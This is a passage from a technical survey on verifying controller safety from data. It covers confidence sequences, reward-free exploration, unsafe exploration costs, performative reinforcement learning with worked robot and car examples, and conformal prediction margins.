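which never falls below $\sqrt{\ln 2/(2b)}$. Ashok and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations per round. A pair that occurs once in every hundred runs would get 100 samples per round, and its margin would stay above 5.9 percentage points forever. Doubling the number of runs in each round, or giving round $i$ a share proportional to $1/i^2$, avoids this problem.

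### A limit that holds at every sample size

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a stated probability that all of them contain the true value. That probability holds even if the team checks the results as often as it likes and stops collecting data for any reason.

One of the sequences that Kueffner and colleagues use comes from a betting game. To test whether a route's crash probability is $q$, a gambler starts with a fortune of 1. Before each trip, the gambler estimates the crash probability from the record so far as $u = (k+1)/(n+2)$, where $k$ is the number of crashes in $n$ trips. A crash multiplies the fortune by $u/q$, and a safe trip multiplies it by $(1-u)/(1-q)$. If $q$ is correct, the average multiplier is

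$$q \cdot \frac{u}{q} + (1-q)\cdot\frac{1-u}{1-q} = 1,$$

so the game is fair. By Ville's inequality, the fortune in such a game has a chance of at most $\delta$ of ever reaching $1/\delta$. If it does reach $1/\delta$, the analyst rejects $q$. The values of $q$ that remain form the interval. After $n$ trips with $k$ crashes, the fortune is

$$M_n(q) = \frac{k!\,(n-k)!}{(n+1)!}\cdot\frac{1}{q^{k}(1-q)^{n-k}},$$

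and a computer can find the two values of $q$ at which it equals $1/\delta$ by repeated bisection.

For the delivery robot's 100 crash-free trips on the narrow route, with $\delta = 2.5\%$, the upper limit is 8.0%, compared with 3.6% for the fixed-size limit and 12.1% when the allowance is divided over 10,000 possible counts. On the wide route, which has far more data, the limit rises only from 1.2% to 1.5%. The team testing the route with a 3% crash rate would need 284 crash-free trips instead of 99 to get a limit below 3% at 95% confidence, but it could check after every trip.

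Kueffner and colleagues also have a version, the value test, for actions with several possible successors. The gambler now bets on which successor comes next, and the set of surviving distributions directly bounds the average value of the next state. This avoids dividing the error allowance among the successors.

They also let the algorithm divide the allowance once, among state-action pairs, instead of first among rounds and then among pairs. Because each pair's sequence covers all later looks at the data, the algorithm can update its values after every sample and immediately use them to choose the next action.

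The study compared 20 methods on 16 models, assuming that the possible transitions were known. Each score below is the ratio of the number of samples a method needed to the number the best method needed on the same model, averaged geometrically over the models.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Value test, interleaved with sampling | 1.3 |
| Betting sequence for each transition, interleaved | 1.5 |
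| Separate rounds, Clopper-Pearson, shares proportional to $1/i^2$ | 5.9 |
| Separate rounds, Clopper-Pearson, allowance halved each round | 19 |
| Corrected version of the 2019 algorithm | 50 |

The study bases its claim of a 50-fold average reduction in samples on the last row, where the comparison is with whichever method did best on each model. The 2019 algorithm needed about 38 times as many samples as the value test alone. The best method with separate rounds needed about 4.5 times as many, so better intervals and a better schedule account for much of the improvement. The averages also depend on the study's choice to count any run over two minutes as twice the worst result on that model.

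### Data for one property or for all of them

Unlike guided sampling, which collects data for one question, reward-free exploration collects data before the team knows the question. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) formalized the task. A learner explores for a number of runs of $H$ steps without seeing any rewards. It then receives a reward function and must compute a near-optimal policy for it from the log alone. The log should work for any number of reward functions, even if someone chooses them after seeing earlier results.

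Their algorithm takes each state and time step in turn and sets the reward to 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise. A standard learning algorithm then finds policies that reach the state at that step, and the method changes them to choose a random action on arrival. For each run in the final log, it picks one policy at random from the full collection.

For any policy, the probability of a state-action pair at a given step is at most $2|S||A|H$ times its probability in the log, except in states that are almost impossible to reach, which the guarantee leaves out. This limits the concentrability coefficient for all policies at once over the remaining states. With 25 states, four actions and 20 steps, the limit is 4,000. In the same example, for an error of 0.05 in the total reward, the algorithm may ignore states that no policy reaches with probability above 0.0000025 at a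 given step.

*Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* shows that a single policy can achieve such coverage. Let $\mu^*$ be the occupancy that maximizes the sum of the logarithms of all pairs' probabilities at every step. The logarithm falls steeply near zero, so this choice avoids neglecting any pair. The condition for a maximum then gives, for every policy $\pi$,

$$\sum_{s,a,h} \frac{\mu_h^\pi(s,a)}{\mu_h^*(s,a)} \le |S||A|H.$$

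For the delivery robot's two routes, $\mu^*$ assigns half the trips to each, and the two ratios sum to 2 for every controller. In a larger system, the team has to approximate $\mu^*$ without knowing the transition probabilities. The paper does this with a single run of an online learning algorithm.

Collecting enough data for every possible objective takes many runs. If the transition probabilities may vary from step to step, the required number grows as $|S|^2|A|H^3/\varepsilon^2$, and the paper proves that no method can improve on this rate except by logarithmic factors. If the objective comes from a known, fairly small set, the rate falls to $|S||A|H^3/\varepsilon^2$ for small $\varepsilon$, a thousandfold difference in a system with 1,000 states. The rate is higher for every objective because getting the averages right for all value functions at once requires an accurate estimate of the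 whole distribution over an action's successors, which takes more samples as the number of successors grows. Estimating the average of one fixed value function takes about the same number of samples however many successors there are.

A guided log can still be used to check other properties, because its transitions are genuine samples and a confidence sequence for each pair, unlike a fixed-size interval, remains valid when the property changes. But the bounds may be wide, and the log for the Rabin model would support few conclusions about a property that depends on the other 93% of the states.

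A reward-free log supports any objective within the chosen number of steps, at the chosen accuracy, but it doesn't automatically support longer tasks. For either kind of log, the team should record the probability with which it chose each action so it can use importance sampling later.

### Properties without a time limit

When a property has no time limit, some prior knowledge is needed however much data is collected. The algorithm of Ashok and colleagues needs either $p_{\min}$ or the number of successors of each state-action pair. They prove that a version of it eventually reaches any required precision, but the proof requires far too many simulations to be practical. The more useful guarantee in practice is that the interval the algorithm returns is valid whenever it stops. That interval may be wide even for a small system. For one 41-state Markov chain with a true value of 0.7, it still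 ran from 0.11 to 0.99 after half an hour, although the successors were known.

For temporal-logic objectives such as "visit both loading bays again and again", the analyst first extends the state with a memory of progress towards the objective. The algorithm by Perez and colleagues then also explores optimistically, treating any state-action pair with fewer than $k$ samples as if it led to certain success. It computes the best policy under that assumption and follows it for $T$ steps, where $T$ is the recurrence time. It repeats this until every pair the policy can reach within $T$ steps has at least $k$ samples. The algorithm requires the number of states, the number of actions and either $T$ or a bound on $T$ derived from $p_{\min}$, but not knowledge of which transitions are possible.

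The required number of samples per pair is

$$k = \frac{|S|^2T^2}{2\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2|S||A|}{\delta}.$$

In a test on a small grid, the combined model had 12 states, four actions and a recurrence time of 19 steps. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the formula gives about 71 million samples for each of the 48 state-action pairs. The simulation took about 40 minutes. The theorem then guarantees a policy whose success probability is within $6\varepsilon$, or 30 percentage points, of the best possible. This guarantee is very conservative here, since every observed run returned an optimal policy, but only the 30-point bound is proven.

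Kueffner and colleagues list this algorithm among the procedures that reuse the full error allowance. That criticism doesn't seem to apply, because the algorithm fixes $k$ in advance and never updates a pair's estimate after its $k$th sample. The proof has a smaller gap, because it applies Hoeffding's inequality to one successor and then claims the result for all of them. Dividing the allowance among the successors would close this gap and raise $k$ by about a third in the grid example.

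### The cost of exploring unsafe states

These methods learn how dangerous an action is by trying it. Kueffner and colleagues acknowledge that their setting includes exploring unsafe states. When the goal is to find how high the crash probability could be under any controller, guided sampling even steers toward crashes.

Guided sampling can also cause crashes when the goal is a safe arrival. In the delivery robot's log, the upper limit on the probability of arrival is 100% for the narrow route and about 99.2% for the wide route. Guided sampling would therefore choose the narrow route until its upper limit fell below 99.2%. At the narrow route's true crash rate of 2%, this would take about 600 more trips and cause about 12 crashes, six more than the same number of trips on the wide route. Limits that allow repeated checks would require even more trips. A team that needs only a crash probability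 below 1.5% already has a suitable controller, which is to always take the wide route. Further exploration is worthwhile only if finding a better controller justifies the crashes.

Collecting data in a simulator avoids physical harm, and all the experiments in this section used simulated models. But the resulting guarantee applies only to the simulator. If its transition probabilities differ from those of the real system, more simulated runs make the estimate more precise but don't correct it. It is safer to use the simulator to identify which transitions most affect the property, then collect real data on those.

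A shield can prevent some accidents, but it needs information about the risk before exploration begins. With a tolerated risk of 5%, the shield of Galesloot and colleagues blocks the narrow route. Unblocking it would require at least 738 recorded trips on that route, even if none ended in a crash, but the robot can't make those trips while the route is blocked. The team would have to get this data elsewhere or temporarily accept a higher risk.

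Another option is to add a little randomness to the logging policy. If the robot took the narrow route in 5% of trips instead of 1%, its overall crash rate would rise only from 1.01% to 1.05%. Collecting 600 narrow trips would take 12,000 trips in total and would still cause about six more crashes than if those 600 trips had used the wide route. But the crashes would be spread over a longer period, and the team could stop if the narrow route proved worse than expected.

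Small random deviations work less well in long tasks. If reaching a state takes three particular deviations in a row and each has a probability of 1%, only one attempt in a million succeeds. Jin and colleagues note that a random walk can take exponentially long to reach a remote part of an environment. Getting there efficiently requires a policy that steers toward it, which increases exposure to any dangers on the way.

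## What happens to a guarantee when deployment changes the environment?

Even well-planned data collection relies on the assumption that the transition probabilities are the same under every policy. This assumption often fails where machines share space with people. Pedestrians may step out more readily in front of cars that always stop, and warehouse workers may no longer look out for a robot that passes every few minutes. In such cases, deploying a new controller changes the probabilities on which its guarantee depends.

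### The log describes a different environment

In a performative environment, each policy $\pi$ has its own MDP, $M(\pi)$. The states and actions stay the same, but the transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a;\pi)$ are those that hold once the surroundings have adjusted to $\pi$. As a log made under the logging policy $\pi_D$ grows, its frequencies approach the logging policy's own probabilities:

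$$\frac{N(s,a,s')}{N(s,a)} \;\to\; P(s' \mid s,a;\pi_D).$$

The log reflects transition probabilities under the logging policy, but the new controller will face $P(s' \mid s,a;\pi)$, which depends on its own policy $\pi$. So even an unlimited log that covers every state and action estimates the wrong probabilities, and more data narrows the confidence intervals around those wrong values. Importance sampling has the same problem, because its weights are correct only if the transition probabilities are equal under both policies and cancel out.

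*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical case in which a model predicts that a sepsis patient's blood pressure is about to fall, and doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone in time to prevent it. The records then contain many patients with a high predicted risk and a good outcome, so the model seems to overestimate the risk. An analyst who used these records to verify a system that runs without the predictions could underestimate the risk, unless the records show which treatments the predictions prompted.

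### How far can the risk move?

A limit on how strongly the environment responds gives a simple protection. Suppose the switch from $\pi_D$ to $\pi$ changes the next-state distribution by at most $e$ in total variation at every state-action pair that the new controller visits. Let $x_H^{\text{log}}$ and $x_H^{\text{dep}}$ be the new controller's probabilities of reaching the bad states within $H$ steps in $M(\pi_D)$ and $M(\pi)$. The value-difference identity, which earlier compared a true model with a learned one, applies to these two environments in the same way. Each of the $H$ steps adds an error of at most $e$, so

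$$\big|x_H^{\text{dep}} - x_H^{\text{log}}\big| \le H e.$$

An analyst who has computed an upper bound on the controller's risk from the log can add $He$ to that bound and keep the same confidence level.

Suppose a cautious new car has a 0.2% chance of a collision each time a pedestrian steps out in front of it. In the log, recorded from a more assertive car, pedestrians step out at 5% of crossings. At that rate, the new car's collision risk is 0.01% per crossing, or 9.5% over 1,000 crossings. But once pedestrians learn that this car always gives way, they step out at 15% of crossings. The risk per crossing triples to 0.03%, and the risk over 1,000 crossings rises to 25.9%. With one step per crossing, $e$ is 0.0002, so the bound allows a rise of 20 percentage points, compared with the actual rise of 16.4 points.

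The bound depends on how engineers divide a crossing into steps. If "pedestrian in the road" is a separate state, the probability of entering it rises by ten points, so $e$ is 0.1 and the bound reaches 100 points after ten crossings. The change calculated from the identity is still small, because that state is at most 0.2 points more dangerous than an empty road. Merging the steps of a crossing prevents the bound from growing this quickly.

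Another option is to enlarge each set of distributions in the interval MDP by $e$ and rerun robust value iteration. For the car, the worst-case collision risk is then 0.03% per crossing, so the result is exactly 25.9%, apart from estimation error.

The hard part is finding $e$. It doesn't shrink as the log grows, and a log made under a single policy contains no information about it. The analyst has to assume a value or observe how the environment responds to another policy.

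### From forecasts to controllers

Economists studied this kind of feedback long before machine learning researchers did. The survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces it to two papers from 1954, one by Grunberg and Modigliani on prices and one by Simon on election forecasts, which can draw voters towards the leader or the underdog. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon argued that a forecaster could in principle find a forecast that comes true after people react to it, as long as the outcome depends continuously on the forecast.

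Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) brought the idea into machine learning in *Performative Prediction*, an earlier paper with the same main title. In their example, a bank charges a higher interest rate when it predicts a high risk of default, and the higher rate makes default more likely. The term comes from the philosophy of language, where a "performative" sentence such as "I apologize" carries out an action instead of describing one.

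Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, extended the framework to policies whose actions lead from state to state. As before, let $\rho(\pi', M)$ be the expected total of discounted rewards that policy $\pi'$ earns in model $M$. A policy $\pi$ is performatively stable if no other policy would earn more in the environment that $\pi$ creates:

$$\rho(\pi, M(\pi)) \ge \rho(\pi', M(\pi)) \quad\text{for all } \pi'.$$

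It is performatively optimal if no other policy would earn more in the environment which that other policy creates:

$$\rho(\pi, M(\pi)) \ge \rho(\pi', M(\pi')) \quad\text{for all } \pi'.$$

Suppose a robot can take aisle A or aisle B, and its only aim is to avoid crashes. Aisle B has a crash rate of 2%. In aisle A, workers make way for a robot they rarely see but pay less attention to one that comes often, so its crash rate is 1% plus 4% times the share of trips that use it.

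| Share of trips through A | Crash rate in A | Crash rate in B | Overall crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| 1/8 (optimal) | 1.5% | 2% | 1.94% |
| 1/4 (stable) | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 5% | 2% | 5% |

At a share of one quarter, both aisles are equally dangerous, so the robot can't gain by switching. The optimal share is lower, but it isn't stable. Aisle A then looks safer than B, so an engineer who ignores the workers' reaction would send more trips through A. Mandal and colleagues give a similar example with one state and two actions.

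### Repeated retraining

The usual response to a changed environment is to collect new data and retrain. Repeated retraining does this in a loop. Each round deploys a policy, learns the environment that policy creates, and computes the best policy for that environment, which is deployed next. If the process converges, the final policy is stable, meaning that it is the best policy for the environment it creates.

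In the aisle example, repeated retraining never settles on one aisle. While the robot always takes aisle B, aisle A has a crash rate of 1%, which a few test trips would be enough to estimate, so retraining sends every trip through A. The crash rate there then rises to 5%, so the next round sends every trip back through B. Each time the robot switches to A, the 1% estimate is accurate for conditions before the switch, but the robot then crashes five times as often as estimated.

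For prediction models, Perdomo and colleagues found conditions that rule out such cycles. The data distribution must change by at most $\varepsilon$ times the change in the model's parameters. The loss function must have curvature of at least $\alpha$, and its slope must change at a rate of at most $\beta$. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance between any two models by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\alpha$. If this factor is below 1, retraining converges to a single stable model. They also constructed cases in which retraining fails when any one condition doesn't hold.

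A policy's expected reward is linear in the occupancy, so it has no such curvature. Mandal and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{s,a} d(s,a)^2$, where $d(s,a)$ is the discounted number of visits, not scaled to sum to one. The penalty is smaller for policies that spread their visits evenly, so the best policy shifts gradually instead of jumping from one aisle to the other. With $\lambda$ equal to three percentage points, the robot settles into using aisle A for 40% of its trips. But its crash rate is then 2.24%, higher than at the stable share of one quarter.

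Their theorem assumes that the rewards and transition probabilities change by at most $\varepsilon_r$ and $\varepsilon_p$ times the change in $d$. Retraining then converges if

$$\lambda > \frac{12\,|S|^{3/2}\,(2\varepsilon_r + 5|S|\varepsilon_p)}{(1-\gamma)^4}.$$

With 25 states, four actions, a discount factor of 0.95, $\varepsilon_p = 0.01$ and rewards that don't change with the policy, $\lambda$ has to exceed 300 million. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 20 in total, but the penalty would be at least 600 million, so the rewards would hardly influence the resulting policy.

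A much smaller penalty can work in practice. In a simulated grid world where one agent steered and others could override its moves, retraining with $\lambda = 1$ converged if the others responded smoothly enough to changes in the first agent's policy. It failed to converge when they responded sharply to small changes.

Coverage matters again when the learner has only samples. Each round of retraining uses a log from the current policy, so Mandal and colleagues assume that this policy visits everything the next one needs. Formally, they assume a bound on the concentrability coefficient of the best policy in the changed environment. A robot that always takes aisle B violates this condition because it records nothing about aisle A. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) extends the results to very large state spaces with linear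 structure, but it also requires a coverage condition.

### When people adapt slowly

In the models discussed so far, the environment adjusts immediately to each policy. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) instead makes each round's environment depend on both the current policy and the previous environment. If the previous environment's influence is below 1 in a suitable sense, the environment approaches a limiting MDP as long as the same policy stays deployed. Stability is then defined in terms of this limit.

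If pedestrians adapt slowly to the cautious car, a trial can understate the collision risk. Suppose the share of crossings where pedestrians step out in front of the car starts at 5% and closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 15% each week. After four weeks it has reached 8.4%. A verifier who treated that share as final would compute a collision risk of 15.5% over 1,000 crossings, instead of the 25.9% risk at a 15% share.

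If the verifier knows a limit on how slowly the environment adapts, it can use the last observed change to bound the changes still to come. When each week's change is at most $c$ times the previous one, the later changes add up to at most $c/(1-c)$ times the latest. In the example, $c$ is 0.9, so this factor is 9. The share rose by 0.73 points in the fourth week, so it can rise by at most another 6.6 points, back to 15%. In a real trial, the analyst would also have to allow for sampling error, which the factor of 9 would magnify.

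Rank and colleagues compared three ways to retrain in such an environment. Ordinary retraining changes the policy every round, while delayed retraining keeps each policy in place for several rounds before changing it. Their own method, mixed delayed retraining, also delays retraining but uses the data from several rounds together. It converged significantly faster than the other two in their simulations. But pooling has a drawback for a verifier, because data from the early rounds describe an environment that hasn't finished adapting.

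### Searching for the optimal policy

Until 2025, algorithms for performative reinforcement learning aimed at stable policies. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first algorithm that provably finds a nearly optimal policy in polynomial time. It deploys slightly different versions of a policy, measures how their performance differs, and uses the differences to estimate how to improve the policy. Each version is tested in the environment it creates, so the measurement includes the environment's response to that version.

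The proof requires the environment to respond smoothly to changes in the policy, and every policy to visit every state sufficiently often. It also requires the algorithm's added reward for random behaviour to outweigh the environment's response. With 25 states, four actions and a discount factor of 0.95, the theorem's constants allow the transition probabilities to change by only about $10^{-8}$ times the change in the policy, even if all states are visited equally often. If this condition fails, the algorithm may still find good policies, but the proof no longer guarantees that they are nearly optimal.

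The method also requires trying policies in the real environment before anyone has verified them there. The team could use the limit $He$ to determine in advance which trials are acceptable, but only if they already know how strongly the environment can respond.

### Stability without sensitivity conditions

When an environment responds abruptly to a deployed model, a stable model may not exist. In an example by Perdomo and colleagues, a forecaster announces a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least one half and 1 otherwise. No forecast is stable, and retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Even if the response is continuous, finding a stable model can be PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as a class of fixed-point problems with no known efficient algorithm.

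In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) avoid both problems by running a no-regret algorithm and then picking at random among the models it deployed. A no-regret algorithm's average loss over many rounds comes close to that of the best fixed model in hindsight. The resulting mixture is approximately stable however the population responds, because no fixed model would have done much better on the data the deployed models produced. In the forecasting example, a stable mixture gives a forecast just below one half or just above it with equal probability. Both outcomes are then equally common, so no fixed forecast does noticeably better.

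*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) proves that a learner can turn a stable mixture into a single stable predictor if the older sensitivity conditions hold, so randomness is unnecessary in that case.

In September 2026, Debmalya Mandal showed that the result for mixtures only partly carries over to controllers. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, considers a mixture $\mu$ from which the operator draws a policy for each run, and assumes that the environment responds to the policy drawn. Let $\Delta_\pi(s,\pi')$ be the average gain from letting $\pi'$ choose one action in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards, in the environment $M(\pi)$. The mixture's stability gap is

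$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\max_{\pi'}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim \mu}\Big[\sum_s d(s)\,\Delta_\pi(s,\pi')\Big].$$

For global stability, $d(s)$ is how often the alternative policy $\pi'$ would visit $s$ in $M(\pi)$, so the gap is exactly how much more reward $\pi'$ would have received on average. For local stability, $d(s)$ is how often the deployed policy visits $s$, so the gap only measures the benefit of small changes to that policy.

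Mandal's algorithm reaches local stability without any assumption about the environment's response. In each state it raises the probability of high-value actions, and does so faster in states the current policy visits often. However, with 25 states, four actions and a discount factor of 0.95, the bound requires about 690,000 deployments to bring the gap down to 2, a tenth of the largest possible total reward.

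Mandal's counterexample shows that global stability can be impossible. A run has to survive a chain of stages, so its value is proportional to a reachability probability. Each stage offers one safe action and one risky action. The environment sets which is which for the whole chain, always in the way that makes the deployed policy less likely to survive.

Suppose a run has ten stages, and a risky action ends it with probability 10%. A policy that tosses a fair coin between the risky action and a safe one at each stage survives with probability $0.95^{10}$, or 59.9%. Two policies that deviate very slightly from the fair coin in opposite directions trigger opposite versions of the environment, which differ in which action is risky. An equal mixture of these two policies is locally stable in the limit, because any small change gains as much in one version as it loses in the other. But a policy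 that always takes the first action would survive with probability 100% in one version and 34.9% in the other, an average of 67.4%. The mixture is therefore not globally stable, and Mandal proves that no other mixture is either.

If the operator deployed the policy that always takes the first action, the environment would change to make that action risky, and only 34.9% of runs would survive. The fair coin is performatively optimal because, for any policy, the product of its survival probabilities in the two versions is at most $0.95^{20}$, so the lower of the two can't exceed $0.95^{10}$. This optimal controller still fails a stability test because the test evaluates the alternative in an environment that the alternative wouldn't create if deployed.

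Mandal recovers approximate global stability by assuming that, whatever the policy, every next-state distribution stays close to a fixed reference distribution. The absolute differences between them must add up to at most $\epsilon_P$, which is the same as a total variation distance of at most $\epsilon_P/2$. The response may be abrupt within that range. A second algorithm then brings the gap down to a floor of

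$$\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_P}{(1-\gamma)^3}.$$

With a discount factor of 0.95 and $\epsilon_P = 0.01$, this floor is 76, but the total reward can't exceed 20. The guarantee is informative only if $\epsilon_P$ is below about 0.0026.

Some floor is unavoidable, but it may be far lower than the algorithm's. Mandal proves that a learner with at least 20 actions and a limited number of sample runs (about 8,300 for 20 actions) can't always get below $\gamma\epsilon_P/(8(1-\gamma))$. In the same example, this bound is about 0.024, roughly 3,200 times smaller than the algorithm's floor. For a learner that fully observes the changed environment, the proven lower bound grows only with the square of $\epsilon_P$.

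### What a stable policy offers a verifier

An operator has no reason to retrain a stable policy, so the environment the policy creates can persist. Logs from that environment then stay relevant to the policy's future operation. This makes verification easier to plan, but it doesn't make the policy safe, because a policy can be stable even when every available policy is dangerous in the environment it creates.

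Retraining can even converge to the most dangerous policy. Suppose a robot divides its trips between two corridors, and workers keep the busier one clearer. The crash rate in each corridor is 3% minus 2% times the corridor's share of trips. Always using the same corridor gives a crash rate of 1%, while an even split gives 2%, the highest of any policy. The even split is stable because both corridors are then equally dangerous. If the penalty $\lambda$ is three percentage points, retraining converges to the even split from any starting point. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes the same effect in prediction models, with an example where methods for finding stable models converge to the one with the highest loss.

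A safety certificate for a performative environment has to bound

$$x_\pi^{M(\pi)}(s_0) \le p,$$

the crash probability of the new controller in the environment that this controller creates. Neither stability nor optimality implies this inequality, and a policy can satisfy it without being stable or optimal. Rewards may also include speed or comfort, so a policy can be optimal for reward and still crash more often than another.

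*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that an analyst can check a model's stability using only the data distribution it creates, whereas checking optimality requires comparing it with every other model, each evaluated on the distribution that model creates. Checking the inequality is like checking stability, because a safety limit also concerns a single controller in a single environment. Once the environment has settled, the intervals and robust value iteration from earlier sections apply to a fresh log of the deployed controller. But this evidence comes only after deployment, and collecting it exposes people to the risk in question.

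Other statistical work deals with prediction rather than control. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives a central limit theorem that gives confidence intervals for models whose predictions influence the data. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) bounds a model's future error using the observed share of people who changed their behaviour because of its predictions, such as drivers who took another route. That share is evidence about how strongly people respond, but a crash probability also depends on what they do and in which states.

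### A documented feedback loop in house prices

The property website Zillow publishes the Zestimate, an automatic estimate of a home's market value. Buyers and sellers can use it when they negotiate, and their transactions then provide data for later estimates. A log of estimates and sale prices can't prove that one influences the other, because valuable homes would have high estimates and high prices even if neither did.

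Researchers have therefore used changes in the estimate that had nothing to do with the home. Yu (2020) studied 120,482 properties sold in the Philadelphia area between May 2017 and May 2019 and found that sale prices responded to such changes. *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?* used updates to Zillow's algorithm in the same way and confirmed the feedback loop. Listings and sales responded significantly to the estimate, and the estimates for a home and comparable homes changed soon after someone listed or sold the home.

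The same study simulated how a disturbance would spread and found that it would fade, mainly because each step of the loop passes on less than the full change. Retraining converges for the same reason. But a disturbance that fades can still do damage. If half of every change in the estimate came back through later sales, the total effect would be twice the initial error. Data from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic also showed disturbances dying out, but that shock came from outside the loop, so it is weaker evidence about errors that the algorithm causes.

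Although the Zestimate is a forecast rather than a controller, a similar design could measure how people respond to a controller. A team could introduce small policy changes at randomly chosen sites and compare the transition probabilities there with those at other sites. Randomizing by site is better than randomizing by trip because people form expectations over many encounters.

### Does it help to stay close to the logging policy?

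A controller that differs little from the old one may provoke little response. To turn this intuition into a guarantee, the analyst needs to assume that the environment responds in proportion to the change in policy. If $D(\pi,\pi_D)$ measures the distance between the two policies, the assumption is that the total variation change at every relevant pair is at most $L\,D(\pi,\pi_D)$ for a known number $L$. The extra risk over $H$ steps is then at most

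$$H\,L\,D(\pi,\pi_D).$$

Chen and Huang use a sensitivity condition of this kind, based on the distance between policies. Mandal and colleagues base theirs on the distance between occupancies, which is less practical before deployment because the new controller's occupancy depends on how the environment responds.

Suppose a compromise car behaves like the cautious one at a fraction $c$ of crossings and like the old one at the rest, with a collision risk of 0.2% per encounter in both cases. The table compares two possible pedestrian responses. In the first, the share of crossings where pedestrians step out rises in proportion to $c$. In the second, that share stays at 5% until $c$ reaches 10% and then jumps to 15%.

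| Cautious crossings | Risk over 1,000 crossings, proportional response | Risk over 1,000 crossings, sudden response |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 5% | 10.4% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 11.3% | 25.9% |
| 100% | 25.9% | 25.9% |

With the proportional response, $L$ is 0.0002, so keeping $c$ at or below 5% limits the extra risk to one percentage point. With the sudden response, a car that is cautious at only 10% of crossings causes the full increase, even though trials at 2%, 5% and 8% would have shown no change.

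Sudden responses also occur in practice. Farina and Perdomo cite research on Wisconsin schools, which give extra support to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. The actual graduation rate jumps at that cutoff, so a tiny change in the prediction model can move a student across it and substantially change their actual chance of graduating.

The range condition in Mandal's paper limits how far the environment can shift, however abruptly it responds to a new policy. If every policy's transition probabilities lie within $\epsilon_P/2$ of the same reference in total variation, those of any two policies differ by at most $\epsilon_P$, so the analyst can set $e = \epsilon_P$. Keeping the new policy close to the old one doesn't tighten this bound, because it is the same for all policies.

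Safe policy improvement doesn't necessarily keep a controller close to the logging policy either. SPIBB copies the logging policy where the log has few records, but it may change the policy completely where records are plentiful, which is often in the busiest places, where people have the most opportunity to notice a change. Its guarantee also compares both policies in the same MDP, while in a performative environment the new policy runs in $M(\pi)$ and the old one ran in $M(\pi_D)$. To account for this difference in a crash probability over $H$ steps, the analyst would have to add $He$ to the tolerance.

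## Can a safety guarantee hold while people react to the controller?

The bound $H\,L\,D(\pi,\pi_D)$ limits how much a crash probability can rise when a controller changes only a little. Newer methods apply the same idea to the clearance a car keeps from a pedestrian's predicted position. Engineers measure how people respond, then adjust the clearance a little at a time. These methods need only a record of past prediction errors, not a Markov model of the pedestrian.

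### A radius from past errors

Conformal prediction turns past prediction errors into a limit on the next one. Suppose a program predicts pedestrians' paths, and a log contains 99 crossings. For each crossing, the analyst finds the largest distance at any moment between the predicted and actual positions. To cover 90% of cases, the analyst takes the 90th smallest of these 99 errors, say 1.2 m. The next pedestrian will stay within 1.2 m of the predicted position throughout the crossing with probability at least 90%.

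This follows from counting. If every ordering of the new error and the 99 old ones is equally likely, the errors are exchangeable, and the new error is among the 90 smallest with probability 90%. The guarantee holds even if the program predicts badly, because large past errors produce a large radius. With $n$ past errors and an allowed failure probability of $\alpha$, the radius is the $k$th smallest error, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$.

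A planner can use the radius directly. If the car has to stay at least 0.8 m from the pedestrian, the planner keeps it at least 2.0 m from the predicted position at every moment. The real distance is then at least 0.8 m whenever the pedestrian stays within the radius around that position.

The 90% is an average over all the logs the analyst might have collected. For nearly half of all logs with 99 crossings, the true coverage is below 90%, usually by a little. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, use a stricter version that holds with confidence $1-\delta$ over the making of the log. It takes the $\lceil n(1-\bar\alpha) \rceil$th smallest error, with

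$$\bar\alpha = \alpha - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

This works only if $\bar\alpha$ is positive. With a 10% allowed failure probability and 95% confidence, the log must contain at least 150 runs. The radius is the largest error in the log with exactly 150 runs, and the 939th smallest with 1,000.

The square-root formula requires more data than necessary. In *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, Cherenson and Panagou (2026) choose the rank from the binomial distribution instead, which lowers the minimum to 29 runs. The difference is much larger for small risks. For an allowed failure probability of 0.1%, the square-root formula requires about 1.5 million runs, while the binomial method requires 2,995.

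### Why the old errors stop applying

Exchangeability fails if the radius changes the car's plan and the plan changes how people walk. Suppose the log comes from a car that kept far from pedestrians, who walked straight on. The prediction errors in this log are small, so the radius is small and the car can pass closer. Pedestrians now step aside, which makes the errors larger, and the 1.2 m radius is no longer enough. A new log would give a larger radius, but that would change the plan again.

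Adding a margin can even make a controller less safe. A later paper, *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026), gives an example with a system whose position must not fall below zero. The model predicts that a positive control raises the position, when such a control actually lowers it. The calibration runs use a constant negative control, which moves the system away from danger, so every run is safe. The analyst computes a margin from the model's errors in these runs and builds it into a safety filter. Near zero, the filter requires a positive control, which pushes the system out of the safe region, and a larger margin makes that control stronger.

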